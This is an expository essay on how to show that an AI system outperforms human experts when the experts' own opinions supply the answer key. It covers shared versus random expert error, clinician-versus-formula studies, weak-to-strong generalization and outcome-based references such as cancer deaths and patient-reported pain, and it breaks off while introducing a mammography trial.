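# How to show that an AI system outperforms human experts when the experts set the standard

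## Why agreement with experts cannot by itself show that a machine is better

To find out whether an AI system judges better than human experts, a researcher needs correct answers to score both against. Sometimes a later event supplies them, as when a borrower repays a loan or defaults. In many fields, though, the only answers available are the experts' own opinions. Radiology is a standard example. *Utilizing a digital swarm intelligence platform to improve consensus among radiologists* (2021) describes how developers often use radiologists' opinions both to train a model and to evaluate it. A model evaluated this way would be marked wrong whenever it corrected the radiologists' mistakes.

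Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network, CheXNet, to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and reported that it outperformed practising radiologists. A program extracted the training labels from radiology reports. For the test, four Stanford University radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience independently labelled 420 other images. Scoring relied on these labels and did not use laboratory results or the later course of illness. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a reader's positive calls that the labels confirm) and recall (the share of labelled positives that the reader finds). CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The team reported a difference of 0.051, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.084.

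The team scored CheXNet against each of the four radiologists, but scored each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet, so CheXNet's labels made up a quarter of the radiologists' key. Including them raised the radiologists' average score. F1 is the same whichever of two label sets serves as the key, so anyone can calculate from the published averages that the radiologists would have averaged about 0.37 if scored only against one another. The study therefore showed that CheXNet agreed with the radiologists rather more than they agreed among themselves. The labels on those 420 images are not enough to determine whether CheXNet was right about pneumonia more often than the radiologists were.

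A *reference standard* is the set of answers researchers use to score a machine or person. The *true answer* is the correct answer, whether or not anyone can observe it. An *agreement score* is the share of cases in which a machine's or person's answer matches the reference standard. The US Food and Drug Administration uses "reference standard" more strictly in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), to mean the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present. It recommends that anyone who compares a test with a lesser method report "agreement" and avoid accuracy terms.

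(Some questions have no true answer until somebody fixes a convention. Andrew Ng, in the letter *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, imagines people who inspect phones for scratches. All of them ignore scratches under 1 mm and report those over 3 mm, and they split on everything between. If a second inspector differs from the first on one phone in ten, "human-level performance" is 90%, and all that the number measures is the disagreement. Ng's remedy is to agree on a threshold, which is surely right for scratches. It will not do for pneumonia, which the patient has or does not have.)

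Experts make two kinds of mistakes. A *random error* is a mistake that one expert makes on a case but that another expert, or the same expert on another day, might not. A *shared error* is a mistake that most experts make on the same cases because they share training, habits or information. Random errors are easy to see because they cause disagreement. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two board-certified radiologists checked the labels of 120 images from each of two public collections. They disagreed about whether the label was correct on 24 images in one collection and 23 in the other. Shared errors are harder to see because experts who make the same mistake agree with each other. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view of the chest, but their readers had only the front view. Four competent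 radiologists could therefore all miss the same pneumonia, and their labels would match.

### The arithmetic of the two kinds of error

Suppose a task has two possible answers and each expert is right on 90% of cases. One expert's answers serve as the reference standard, and a second expert and a perfect machine are scored against them.

If the experts' errors are random and independent, the perfect machine matches the reference whenever the reference expert is right, which is 90% of the time. The second expert matches when both experts are right or both are wrong: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82% of the time. Both scores understate true accuracy, but the machine still correctly ranks above the expert. If instead all experts make the same mistakes on the same 10% of cases, the second expert scores 100% and the perfect machine still scores 90%, so the expert wrongly ranks higher.

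| Agreement with the reference expert | Experts err independently | Experts err on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Second expert (right on 90%) | 82% | 100% |
| Perfect machine (right on 100%) | 90% | 90% |

The reversal does not need anything so extreme as identical mistakes. With two possible answers, two experts disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong, while a perfect machine disagrees with the reference expert whenever that expert is wrong. It follows that, for two equally accurate experts, the perfect machine falls behind as soon as the second expert repeats more than half of the first one's mistakes. And one contestant does better than the perfect machine in the right-hand column, namely a machine that has learned the profession's mistakes along with its knowledge. It scores 100%. (Random mistakes are harder to learn, because they tend to average out over many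 training examples.)

Even where all error is random, scores can be too close together to show who is better. If a task is so hard that experts are right only 60% of the time, the same formula gives the perfect machine a score of 60%, a second expert 52%, and a coin toss 50%. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, found a similar narrowing of the gaps in real data. They compared four AI models with three radiologists on 500 X-rays from *CheXpert* (2019), a public collection whose test images each carry labels from five other radiologists. When the task was to spot support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, and the five labels were unanimous, the three radiologists reached an F1 of 0.98, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 both reached 0.76. Where the five had split three to two, the radiologists dropped to 0.72 and the two models scored 0.74 and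 0.75, so a test using only those images would have ranked the models slightly ahead.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of expert agreement, and trusting a comparison more when it rests on cases with high agreement. This helps with random error but not with errors the experts share, because those occur in the cases where the experts agree. If all five radiologists on a panel make the same mistake, a machine that reads the scan correctly will appear most clearly wrong.

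A small study of knee X-rays gives some idea of how changing the experts can change the result. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students judged 50 images for osteoarthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI assistant. The assistant's training labels came from the same public repository as the first answer key. By that key, assistance raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two residents then regraded the images and placed 23 of them on the border between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, by the new key, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. Most of the original gain had come from the borderline images, where the assistant steered students toward the repository's label. The three readers agreed poorly with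 one another, so the second key was not necessarily more accurate, and leaving out 23 images accounts for much of the difference between the two results. Still, the same decisions by the same students supported different conclusions depending on whose opinion served as the key.

The conclusion therefore depends on which kind of error the experts make. To see whether the pattern of agreement can reveal this, suppose that a machine and two experts, A and B, each read 100 X-rays for one disease, with the following result.

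| Pattern of answers | Cases | Who is right, on reading 1 | Who is right, on reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 81 | Everyone | Everyone |
| Machine and A against B | 9 | Machine and A | B |
| Machine and B against A | 9 | Machine and B | A |
| Machine against A and B | 1 | Machine | A and B |
| Total correct | 100 | Machine 100, each expert 90 | Machine 81, each expert 91 |

The machine agrees with each expert on 90 cases, and the experts agree with each other on 82, just as in the example of independent errors. The machine is perfect on reading 1, but on reading 2 it is clearly worse than either expert, and whenever the experts disagree it matches the one who is wrong. The two readings have the same recorded answers and differ only in the true answers, which nobody recorded. CheXNet's result also shows more agreement between machine and experts than among the experts. Reading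 2 may well be unlikely in most settings, but judging that takes outside knowledge of how experts make mistakes, which the table doesn't contain.

According to the FDA guidance, agreement will be poor if a new test is better than the imperfect method it is compared with, but agreement may also be poor because the new test is bad, and "there is no statistical solution to determining which scenario is the true situation." Agreement rates do put bounds on how accurate the experts and the machine can be, but estimating their accuracy within those bounds requires an assumption about how their errors overlap, which the data can only weakly test. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets from four diagnostic tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. The usual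 statistical checks identified that pair in only 10 to 12% of data sets. In half to two-thirds of data sets, they flagged a pair whose errors were independent.

### Four claims inside "outperforms experts"

Even with a sound reference standard, "outperforms human experts" can refer to claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the machine beats the average expert, which is what Rajpurkar and colleagues claimed for CheXNet. It did not beat the best of their four radiologists, who scored 0.442 to its 0.435, though a gap that small could go either way on new images. The top score in any group is also due partly to luck, so a fair test would pick the best expert on one set of cases and compare that expert with the machine on another. The result can also vary by finding. In *CheXpert*, the model did better than two of three radiologists at recognising consolidation, where fluid or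 other matter fills the air spaces of the lung, but worse than all three at recognising atelectasis, where part of the lung collapses.

A panel is harder to beat than a single expert, at least when its members err independently. If each expert is right 90% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 97.2% of the time, and a vote of five is right 99.1% of the time. A machine that is right 95% of the time is more accurate than any one of these experts but less accurate than a majority vote of any three. If the experts all make the same errors, a panel of any size is right only 90% of the time, and the same machine beats it.

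The strongest claim is that the machine beats experts who have all the time and information they want. CAMELYON16, a contest in finding breast-cancer metastases on 129 lymph-node slides, shows how much time matters. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a reader rates a random diseased slide as more suspicious than a random healthy one. *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery*, a review, reports an AUC of 0.994 for the best algorithm, 0.810 for pathologists under a time limit, and 0.966 for pathologists without one. Another review, *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, gives 0.884 for the best of the time-limited pathologists. The machine's lead is thus 0.184 over the time-limited pathologists, 0.110 over the best of them, and 0.028 over pathologists without a limit. That last figure rests on a single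 pathologist, because 11 of the contest's 12 worked under the time limit. Information also matters. CheXNet's radiologists had neither the side view nor the patient's history, and a radiologist in a hospital would normally expect both.

### The 2023 audit of "superhuman" language systems

Some claims of superiority fail regardless of shared error, because nobody measured the humans properly. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) re-examines two benchmarks on which language models had overtaken the published human scores: SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, and humans ranked eighth on its overall leaderboard.

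The human scores were calculated in different ways. For six SuperGLUE tasks, crowdworkers completed a short training round, and the score came from the majority vote of five workers on 100 questions. For a word-sense task, other researchers averaged individual scores. The first version of SQuAD treated one worker's answer as the human performance and the remaining workers' answers as correct. As in the 82% calculation above, this measures how much people agree and probably understates how good they are.

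Other faults were cruder. On almost all the SuperGLUE tasks, the humans answered only a sample of the test questions, while the machines answered all of them. The sample was 300 of 1,400 questions for the word-sense task and, in the worst case, 3% of the test for a set of yes-or-no questions. The humans' known pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and their pay was not disclosed for one task on which they did badly. Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. A careful reader would lose the mark by answering no, but a machine may still get it because, as Tedeschi and colleagues point out, systems can pick up accidental regularities that run through both the training and the test questions.

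The auditors found no real evidence of superhuman performance, but said they could not claim the opposite either. Their audit records how people made the comparison. It has no bearing on what current models can do, because the systems it examined are long out of date.

Written standards for human baselines have since improved. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, requires developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions under which they worked. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the machine, and drawing them from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This baseline represents the general public, so beating it would not show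 that a machine outperforms experts. Rules like these improve the human baseline, but larger problems remain with the answer key. Elangovan and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that benchmarking typically ignores uncertainty in the experts' answers.

### The order in which to try the methods

Because the danger is shared error, the methods that depend least on expert opinion should come first. The best is an *outcome reference*, a reference standard determined by a later event or an independent measurement rather than by anyone's judgement of the case. The FDA guidance recommends a similar order for diagnostic tests. Evaluators should use the best reference standard if one exists. If it is impractical to apply to everyone, they should apply it to a subset that includes some cases on which the new test and the old method agree. If none exists, they should try to construct one independently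 of the new test's results. If they can't, they should report the results as agreement.

When no outcome is available, the next best standard is an *expert panel*, several experts whose answers are combined, by vote or discussion, into one reference answer. The machine is then compared with *held-out experts*, who did not contribute to the reference used to score them. A panel removes much of the experts' random error but not the errors they share. The next option after a panel is statistical estimation without an answer key. It costs little because it reuses answers that experts have already given, but it relies on assumptions about overlapping errors that are hard to check. It is still worth doing, because *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that assuming errors are independent, even when they are not, gives much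 better estimates than treating one imperfect test as infallible.

Some tasks, such as writing a treatment plan, have no short answer to compare. For these, evaluators use *blinded rating*, in which experts judge answers without knowing whether each came from a machine or a person. Blinding deals with prejudice for or against machines, but it does not help with a mistaken belief that all the raters share, because they will mark down any answer that contradicts it.

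The last method is to show experts the machine's answer with its evidence and measure the *adoption rate*, the share of disagreements in which they then replace their own answer with the machine's. Of the methods that rely on experts, this one has the best chance of exposing a shared error, because good evidence can reveal something a whole profession has overlooked. It ranks last because people also accept bad advice, and because it invites a misuse called *discrepant analysis*, in which researchers re-examine only the cases where a new test and the reference disagree, then correct the reference. This misses every case where the machine and the experts are wrong together. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone, even when a true reference standard is used to resolve each of them.

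## How a machine trained on experts' answers can exceed them

All of these methods assume that a machine can become better than the experts who labelled its training data. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) show in *Who Said What* that the quality of the labels does not limit the quality of the trained network, contrary to the intuition that a machine that only copies its teachers can at best equal them.

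It is wrong because an expert's answers combine a consistent rule with random error, and the rule is much easier to learn. Suppose 1,000 X-rays show the same kind of shadow, which always means pneumonia. The radiologists label 900 of them correctly and miss the other 100 through tiredness or haste. Nothing in the images separates the 100 from the 900, so a model that tries to predict the labels can do no better than give every image a 90% chance of "pneumonia". If it then has to commit to the likelier answer, it answers "pneumonia" all 1,000 times and is always right, while its teachers were right nine times in ten. (A large enough network could instead memorise which 100 images carry the wrong label, and it would then repeat those mistakes.)

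Training on the radiologists' answers in effect combines their votes, even if no two of them saw the same X-ray, so we can estimate how much a model can gain by calculating how often a majority is right. For three independent experts, each right 90% of the time, the 97.2% given earlier is the sum of the cases where all three are right (0.9³ = 72.9%) and those where exactly two are (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%). If each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 51.2% + 38.4% = 89.6% of the time.

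| Each expert is right on | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

With two possible answers, voting lowers accuracy once the experts are wrong more than half the time, as the last row shows. The vote can still be correct when experts are wrong most of the time if there are many possible answers and their mistakes are spread over different wrong ones.

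### Clinicians against models of themselves

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. One task was to predict, from test scores and grades, how professors would later rate their graduate students. According to Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Meehl found that the formulas predicted better than people who were supposedly skilled at it. Dawes could find no study in which people had done better than a formula that used the same information. But researchers had fitted those formulas to the actual results, so Meehl's review did not show that a formula could beat experts by learning from them alone.

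Goldberg (1970) studied that harder case in *Man Versus Model of Man*. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using each patient's 11 scores from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. Each patient also had a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, which Goldberg used only to score the psychologists and the fitted formulas.

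The average psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average formula's had 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, with 25 of the 29 formulas doing better than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the formulas still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

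Goldberg also derived an equation for the gain:

gain = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₛ measures how closely a weighted sum can predict the psychologist's ratings, and Rₑ how closely another can predict the diagnoses. G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and of the diagnoses that the sums leave unexplained. The first term is the gain from removing the psychologist's inconsistency. The second is the loss of any valid insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as recognising a significant combination of scores. With Goldberg's averages, the gain is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.07, and the loss is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. The psychologists had some insight that the formulas lacked, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than that insight raised it.

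If the formulas did better because they removed random error, they should have no advantage over averaged ratings, which contain little of it. Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which raised the correlation to 0.35. A formula fitted to those averages reached only 0.33.

The study's weak point is that the diagnoses were also clinicians' opinions, although Dawes notes that they drew on more extensive information. Goldberg marks only three of the seven groups of patients as "uncontaminated", presumably because their diagnoses did not depend on the questionnaire. The average formula beat the average psychologist in two of those three groups. In the largest, with 181 patients, the formula scored 0.13 and the psychologist 0.20.

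Dawes tested the usual explanation for the formulas' advantage, which was that a formula captures the expert's policy and applies it without lapses. If that is right, the expert's weights should do better than random ones. For each of several data sets, Dawes and a colleague built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the sign of each weight so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. The table gives average correlations with the correct answer.

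| Task | Judges | Formula fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Formula fitted to correct answers, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
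| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Artificial values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights overall, and equal weights did better in every row. This evidence suggests that people are good at judging which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. A formula can therefore outperform an expert without containing any knowledge the expert lacks.

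Dawes knew of one published exception, in which the correct answer was nobody's opinion. Forty-three bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right about 74% of the firms on average, and formulas fitted to their judgements were right about 72%. Goldberg later rescaled some lopsided financial ratios before fitting the formulas, and 72% of the formulas then beat their loan officers. When the gap is this small, a technical choice can decide who wins. (The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right about 80% of the firms.)

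### Neural networks and scattered mistakes

Goldberg's formulas used 11 ready-made scores, whereas a neural network that reads images has to learn which features matter. Guan and colleagues tested whether a network can do this when many of its training labels are wrong. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, they changed some of the labels to one of the nine wrong digits, chosen at random. With correct labels, their network misread 1.01% of new images. With half the labels wrong it misread 2.29%, and with 80% wrong only 8.23%. Even then, the right digit was the most common label, at 20%, compared with about 9% for each wrong one. But the network needed much more data, learning about as much from 60,000 labels of this quality as from 1,000 correct ones.

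Guan and colleagues then studied real doctors, who grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade 55.4% of the time, and one doctor who graded the same image twice repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time. So the doctors made many random errors, but they also differed from one another in consistent ways. To use those differences, the team trained a network to predict separately the grade each of 30 doctors would give, with one more output for all the remaining doctors. The network then learned how much weight to give each prediction.

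Three retina specialists graded the test images and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion disagreed with this consensus on 23.83% of images. Predicting each doctor's opinion separately and averaging the predictions reduced this to 21.86%, and weighting the predictions reduced it to 20.58%. These figures compare networks with each other, so they do not show that any network beat the doctors. The weights were based on how well each doctor's predicted opinions matched what other doctors had said, so a doctor who was right where the others shared a mistake would tend to lose weight.

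Chess allows a cleaner test, because the result of a game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the written moves of online games between players below a chosen rating. The models never received the rules or a view of the board. The team then measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program.

The result depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts the players would. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely move. In the earlier X-ray example, a model at temperature 1 would answer "healthy" a tenth of the time and be no better than the radiologists. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert if every expert is equally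 likely to have labelled any given case. Lowering the temperature turns the model's answer into a majority vote, which can be more accurate than the best expert.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at a level of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, as one would expect if the vote was removing occasional blunders. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes scattered mistakes, while a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In common positions, the stronger players' moves were less varied, which fits this explanation. It is plausible but hardly proven, since there were only three models. They also caution that the result is "just denoising of errors" and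 gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the idea with an invented world of fictional people and places. They trained a language model on short texts that simulated experts wrote about this world. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

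Abreu and colleagues point out that people often share misconceptions about subjects outside their own field, so a plain vote may fail. They describe two other ways a model can exceed the experts. In the first, specialists write more about what they know, as when a lawyer comments on law more often than a cryptographer does, so correct answers outnumber outsiders' mistakes. This helps only if the people who write more on a question tend to be the ones who are right about it. In the second, the model combines facts from different experts to answer a question none of them could answer alone. Both can improve a model more than removing random error does, but both need at least some experts with the relevant knowledge.

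### Strong models with weak teachers

A model may also contain knowledge that its teachers lack. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using models that are now long out of date. They trained a small language model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the pupil, on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to show the best it could do. They measured how much of the gap between the teacher's score and that copy's score the pupil closed. If the teacher scores 60%, the copy 80% and the pupil 70%, the pupil has closed half the gap.

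On 22 language tasks, the largest pupils often closed more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, they closed almost none of it with the weakest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and pupil were closer in size. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, they usually closed about 10%.

Voting can't explain most of this gain, because each pupil had one teacher whose mistakes were far from random. The more likely source is pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. According to Burns and colleagues, the labels only have to bring out knowledge the larger model already has. In their experiments, larger pupils copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones. They also rewarded the pupil for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and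 the strongest pupil, this raised the median share of the gap closed on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Training for longer could undo the gain. On the preference task, pupils much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse, because they began to learn the teacher's mistakes. The team expects that simple training of this kind, given unlimited examples, would produce a perfect copy of the teacher. A theoretical follow-up, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also finds that the teacher's quality limits the pupil and that too much training on the teacher's labels harms it. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the pupil's improvement is at least as large as its disagreement with the teacher. Using disagreement as evidence of superiority would therefore require showing that those assumptions hold.

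Pretraining also depends partly on the experts. A model trained on a profession's textbooks may have absorbed the profession's misconceptions before it is trained on any labels. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour so well that human mistakes will be easier for them to imitate than a small model's mistakes were.

### Mistakes that all the teachers share

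These gains don't extend to errors that all the experts make, unless the model has information from elsewhere. Suppose the radiologists missed their 100 cases because the shadow was unusually faint. Those images would differ visibly from the other 900, and the model would learn to label faint shadows "healthy". More labels from the same radiologists would only reinforce the mistake. According to a 1965 passage that Goldberg quotes, a formula that simulates judges will also misuse a piece of information if the judges have "common misconceptions" about it.

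In Goldberg's study, averaging the ratings of 29 psychologists should have removed most of their random error, yet the average still correlated only 0.35 with the diagnoses. A formula fitted to the diagnoses, using the same 11 scores, reached 0.46 on new patients. Much of the difference probably arose because the psychologists as a group weighted some scores wrongly, an error that no formula trained only on their ratings could have corrected.

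Outcome data can show how to combine experts' observations better than the experts do themselves. Dawes describes a 1972 study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded specific features of each biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the survival times did predict survival from the recorded features. A model trained to reproduce the overall ratings would have been nearly useless for predicting survival.

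Each study that showed a machine surpassing its teachers used some measure of truth that did not come from them, such as diagnoses, the results of chess games or the facts of an invented world. The digit experiment used the original labels. If half of the test labels had been wrong, the network would have scored about 49%, although it was right on almost 98% of the images. A second labeller as unreliable as the first would have scored about 28%, so the network would still have come out ahead, as the perfect machine did in the earlier example of independent errors. Guan and colleagues knew that the mistakes were random because they had introduced them.

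## Look first for an outcome that no expert judged

In ordinary practice, unlike in a study with deliberately planted errors, nobody knows in advance which of the experts' answers are wrong. An outcome reference, such as a laboratory result or a later death, can show which ones were wrong because it does not depend on anyone's judgment of the case.

In the earlier example of 100 X-rays, the same recorded answers fitted two opposite interpretations. If a laboratory test later shows which patients had the disease, the researcher can tell which interpretation is correct, because the machine will have been right on either 100 cases or 81. The test also exposes shared errors, because experts who all miss the same patients are marked wrong even though they agree.

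A few random mistakes in the record of outcomes, such as clerical errors, do little harm. As in the earlier examples of random error, they lower the scores but leave the better contestant ahead. Mistakes that favour one side are more serious. For example, if the doctor who decides whether a patient "had pneumonia" has read the radiologist's report, the radiologist's error can end up in the recorded outcome.

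Before seeing any results, the researcher should decide which event will count, over what period, and how to score it. The AI system and the experts answer the same cases using the same information, all recorded before the event. Someone who has seen neither set of answers records what happened.

### What each kind of outcome can show

| Outcome | Question it can answer | How opinion or other causes get back in |
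|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Was there cancer at the spot that looked suspicious? | A pathologist reads the tissue, and doctors mostly biopsy people they already suspect |
| Laboratory result | Which microbe or substance was present? | Samples can miss it or pick up contamination |
| Follow-up | Did disease appear within a set time after a clear result? | Some disease starts after the reading |
| Survival | How dangerous was the disease? | Treatment, age and other illnesses also affect survival |
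| Patient's report | How much pain or disability does the patient have? | Pain has many causes, and people use rating scales differently |
| Randomised trial | Does using the machine change what happens to people? | The result belongs to the machine, the staff and the treatment together |

Whether an outcome is independent depends on which experts the AI is being compared with. A biopsy result is a fair standard for comparing a machine with radiologists, since neither has seen the tissue, but not for comparing it with pathologists, because the result is itself a pathologist's reading. A laboratory culture depends less on expert judgment. Cultures allowed researchers to check whether the antibiotics recommended by MYCIN, a 1970s program, covered the microbe a patient actually had.

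### Prostate cancer graded against deaths

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by examining the tumour's growth pattern under a microscope. They use the Gleason system, which places each patient in one of five Grade Groups. Pathologists disagree with one another in 30 to 50% of cases, so a pathologist's grade is a poor standard for judging an AI system's. But a grade is meant to indicate how dangerous a cancer is, so it can be checked against death certificates, which record which patients died of the cancer.

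Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, used those deaths to compare a machine with pathologists. They trained a neural network on 112 million small patches of tissue images that pathologists had labelled by growth pattern. They then ran it on slides from 2,807 men whose prostates surgeons in Graz, Austria, had removed between 1995 and 2014. For each man the network measured how much of the tumour showed each pattern, and a formula fitted to the deaths turned those percentages into a risk score. (The team scored each man with a formula fitted to all the others, so that his own death could not influence his score.)

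The comparison covered the 1,517 men whose original pathology report gave a Gleason grade. Half of them had more than 11 years of follow-up. Performance was measured by the C-index, which is based on pairs of patients where the records show who died of the disease first. It measures how often that patient had the higher risk score. Random guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.87 and the pathologists' grades scored 0.79, a difference of 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.15).

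A finely graded score has an advantage over five broad groups, because the groups leave many pairs of men tied. But when the team cut the network's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the pathologists', its C-index fell only to 0.85. Pathologists had put 436 men in the three most dangerous groups. The network put 181 of them in its two mildest, and none of those 181 died of prostate cancer during the follow-up.

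Using these deaths to judge the grades also raises a problem, because doctors use the grade to choose treatment. Suppose a pathologist correctly calls a tumour dangerous, the patient has radiotherapy, and he survives. His survival then counts against the pathologist, even though the radiotherapy may have saved him. To check whether this explained the result, Wulczyn and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1,327 men with no known treatment after surgery. The network scored 0.85 and the pathologists 0.77, the same gap as before.

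The study is good evidence that the machine predicted deaths better than the grades in ordinary hospital reports, but weaker evidence that it would outperform the best pathologists. Only 53 of the 1,517 men died of prostate cancer, so the confidence interval is wide. Some of the grades dated from years when the grading rules were different, and the team had no grades from specialists or consensus panels for comparison. The machine had also learned from data on deaths how much weight to give each growth pattern, while the pathologists applied a fixed system. But the team reported similar results when it converted the percentages directly into Grade Groups, which suggests that consistent measurement accounted for some of the advantage.

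With enough outcome data, a machine does not have to keep the experts' categories. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* (2024) describes a new system with four risk groups, developed using data from 2,647 patients followed for at least ten years. The paper reports that this system predicted outcomes better than the existing five groups.

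### Knee X-rays scored against patients' pain

A patient's own report can reveal a fault in the scale that every expert uses. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may miss something inside the knee.

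*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses an algorithm that Pierson and colleagues (2021) built to investigate this gap. They trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays, labeling each with the pain score the patient had reported for that knee instead of the radiologist's grade. They then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients.

The network's scores accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. This gap narrowed to 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and to 6.1 points among patients with the same network score, so the grades accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's scores for 43%.

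The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, which it could not have done just by recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and guessing the pain from that. How much a network reduced the gap depended on its training patients. Networks trained on a diverse group reduced it 4.9 times as much as the radiologists' grade did, on average, while one trained on the same number of X-rays but no Black patients reduced it 2.3 times as much.

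Radiologists could not have found this by comparing their grades, because they all grade on the same scale. In the knee study described earlier, replacing one set of graders with another changed the conclusion but did not show which set was right. Here the measure came from the patients instead of graders.

The result shows that the X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade leaves out. It doesn't show that radiologists are bad at reading X-rays, since nobody had asked them to predict pain and the network was trained only to do that. The network still left 84% of the variation in pain unexplained, and the team could not identify the features it was using. Testing whether patients with a low grade and a high network score would benefit from surgery would require a separate outcome.

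### A randomised trial of mammography with AI

In breast screening, the natural outcome is the *interval cancer*, a cancer that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Researchers often run an AI system on the earlier mammograms of women who had such a cancer. According to Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026), a review from the University of California, Los Angeles, found that the systems could pick out from about 5% to 78% of these cancers, depending on the study. The reviewers caution that this is potential detection. In a clinic, a radiologist might have dismissed the AI's mark.

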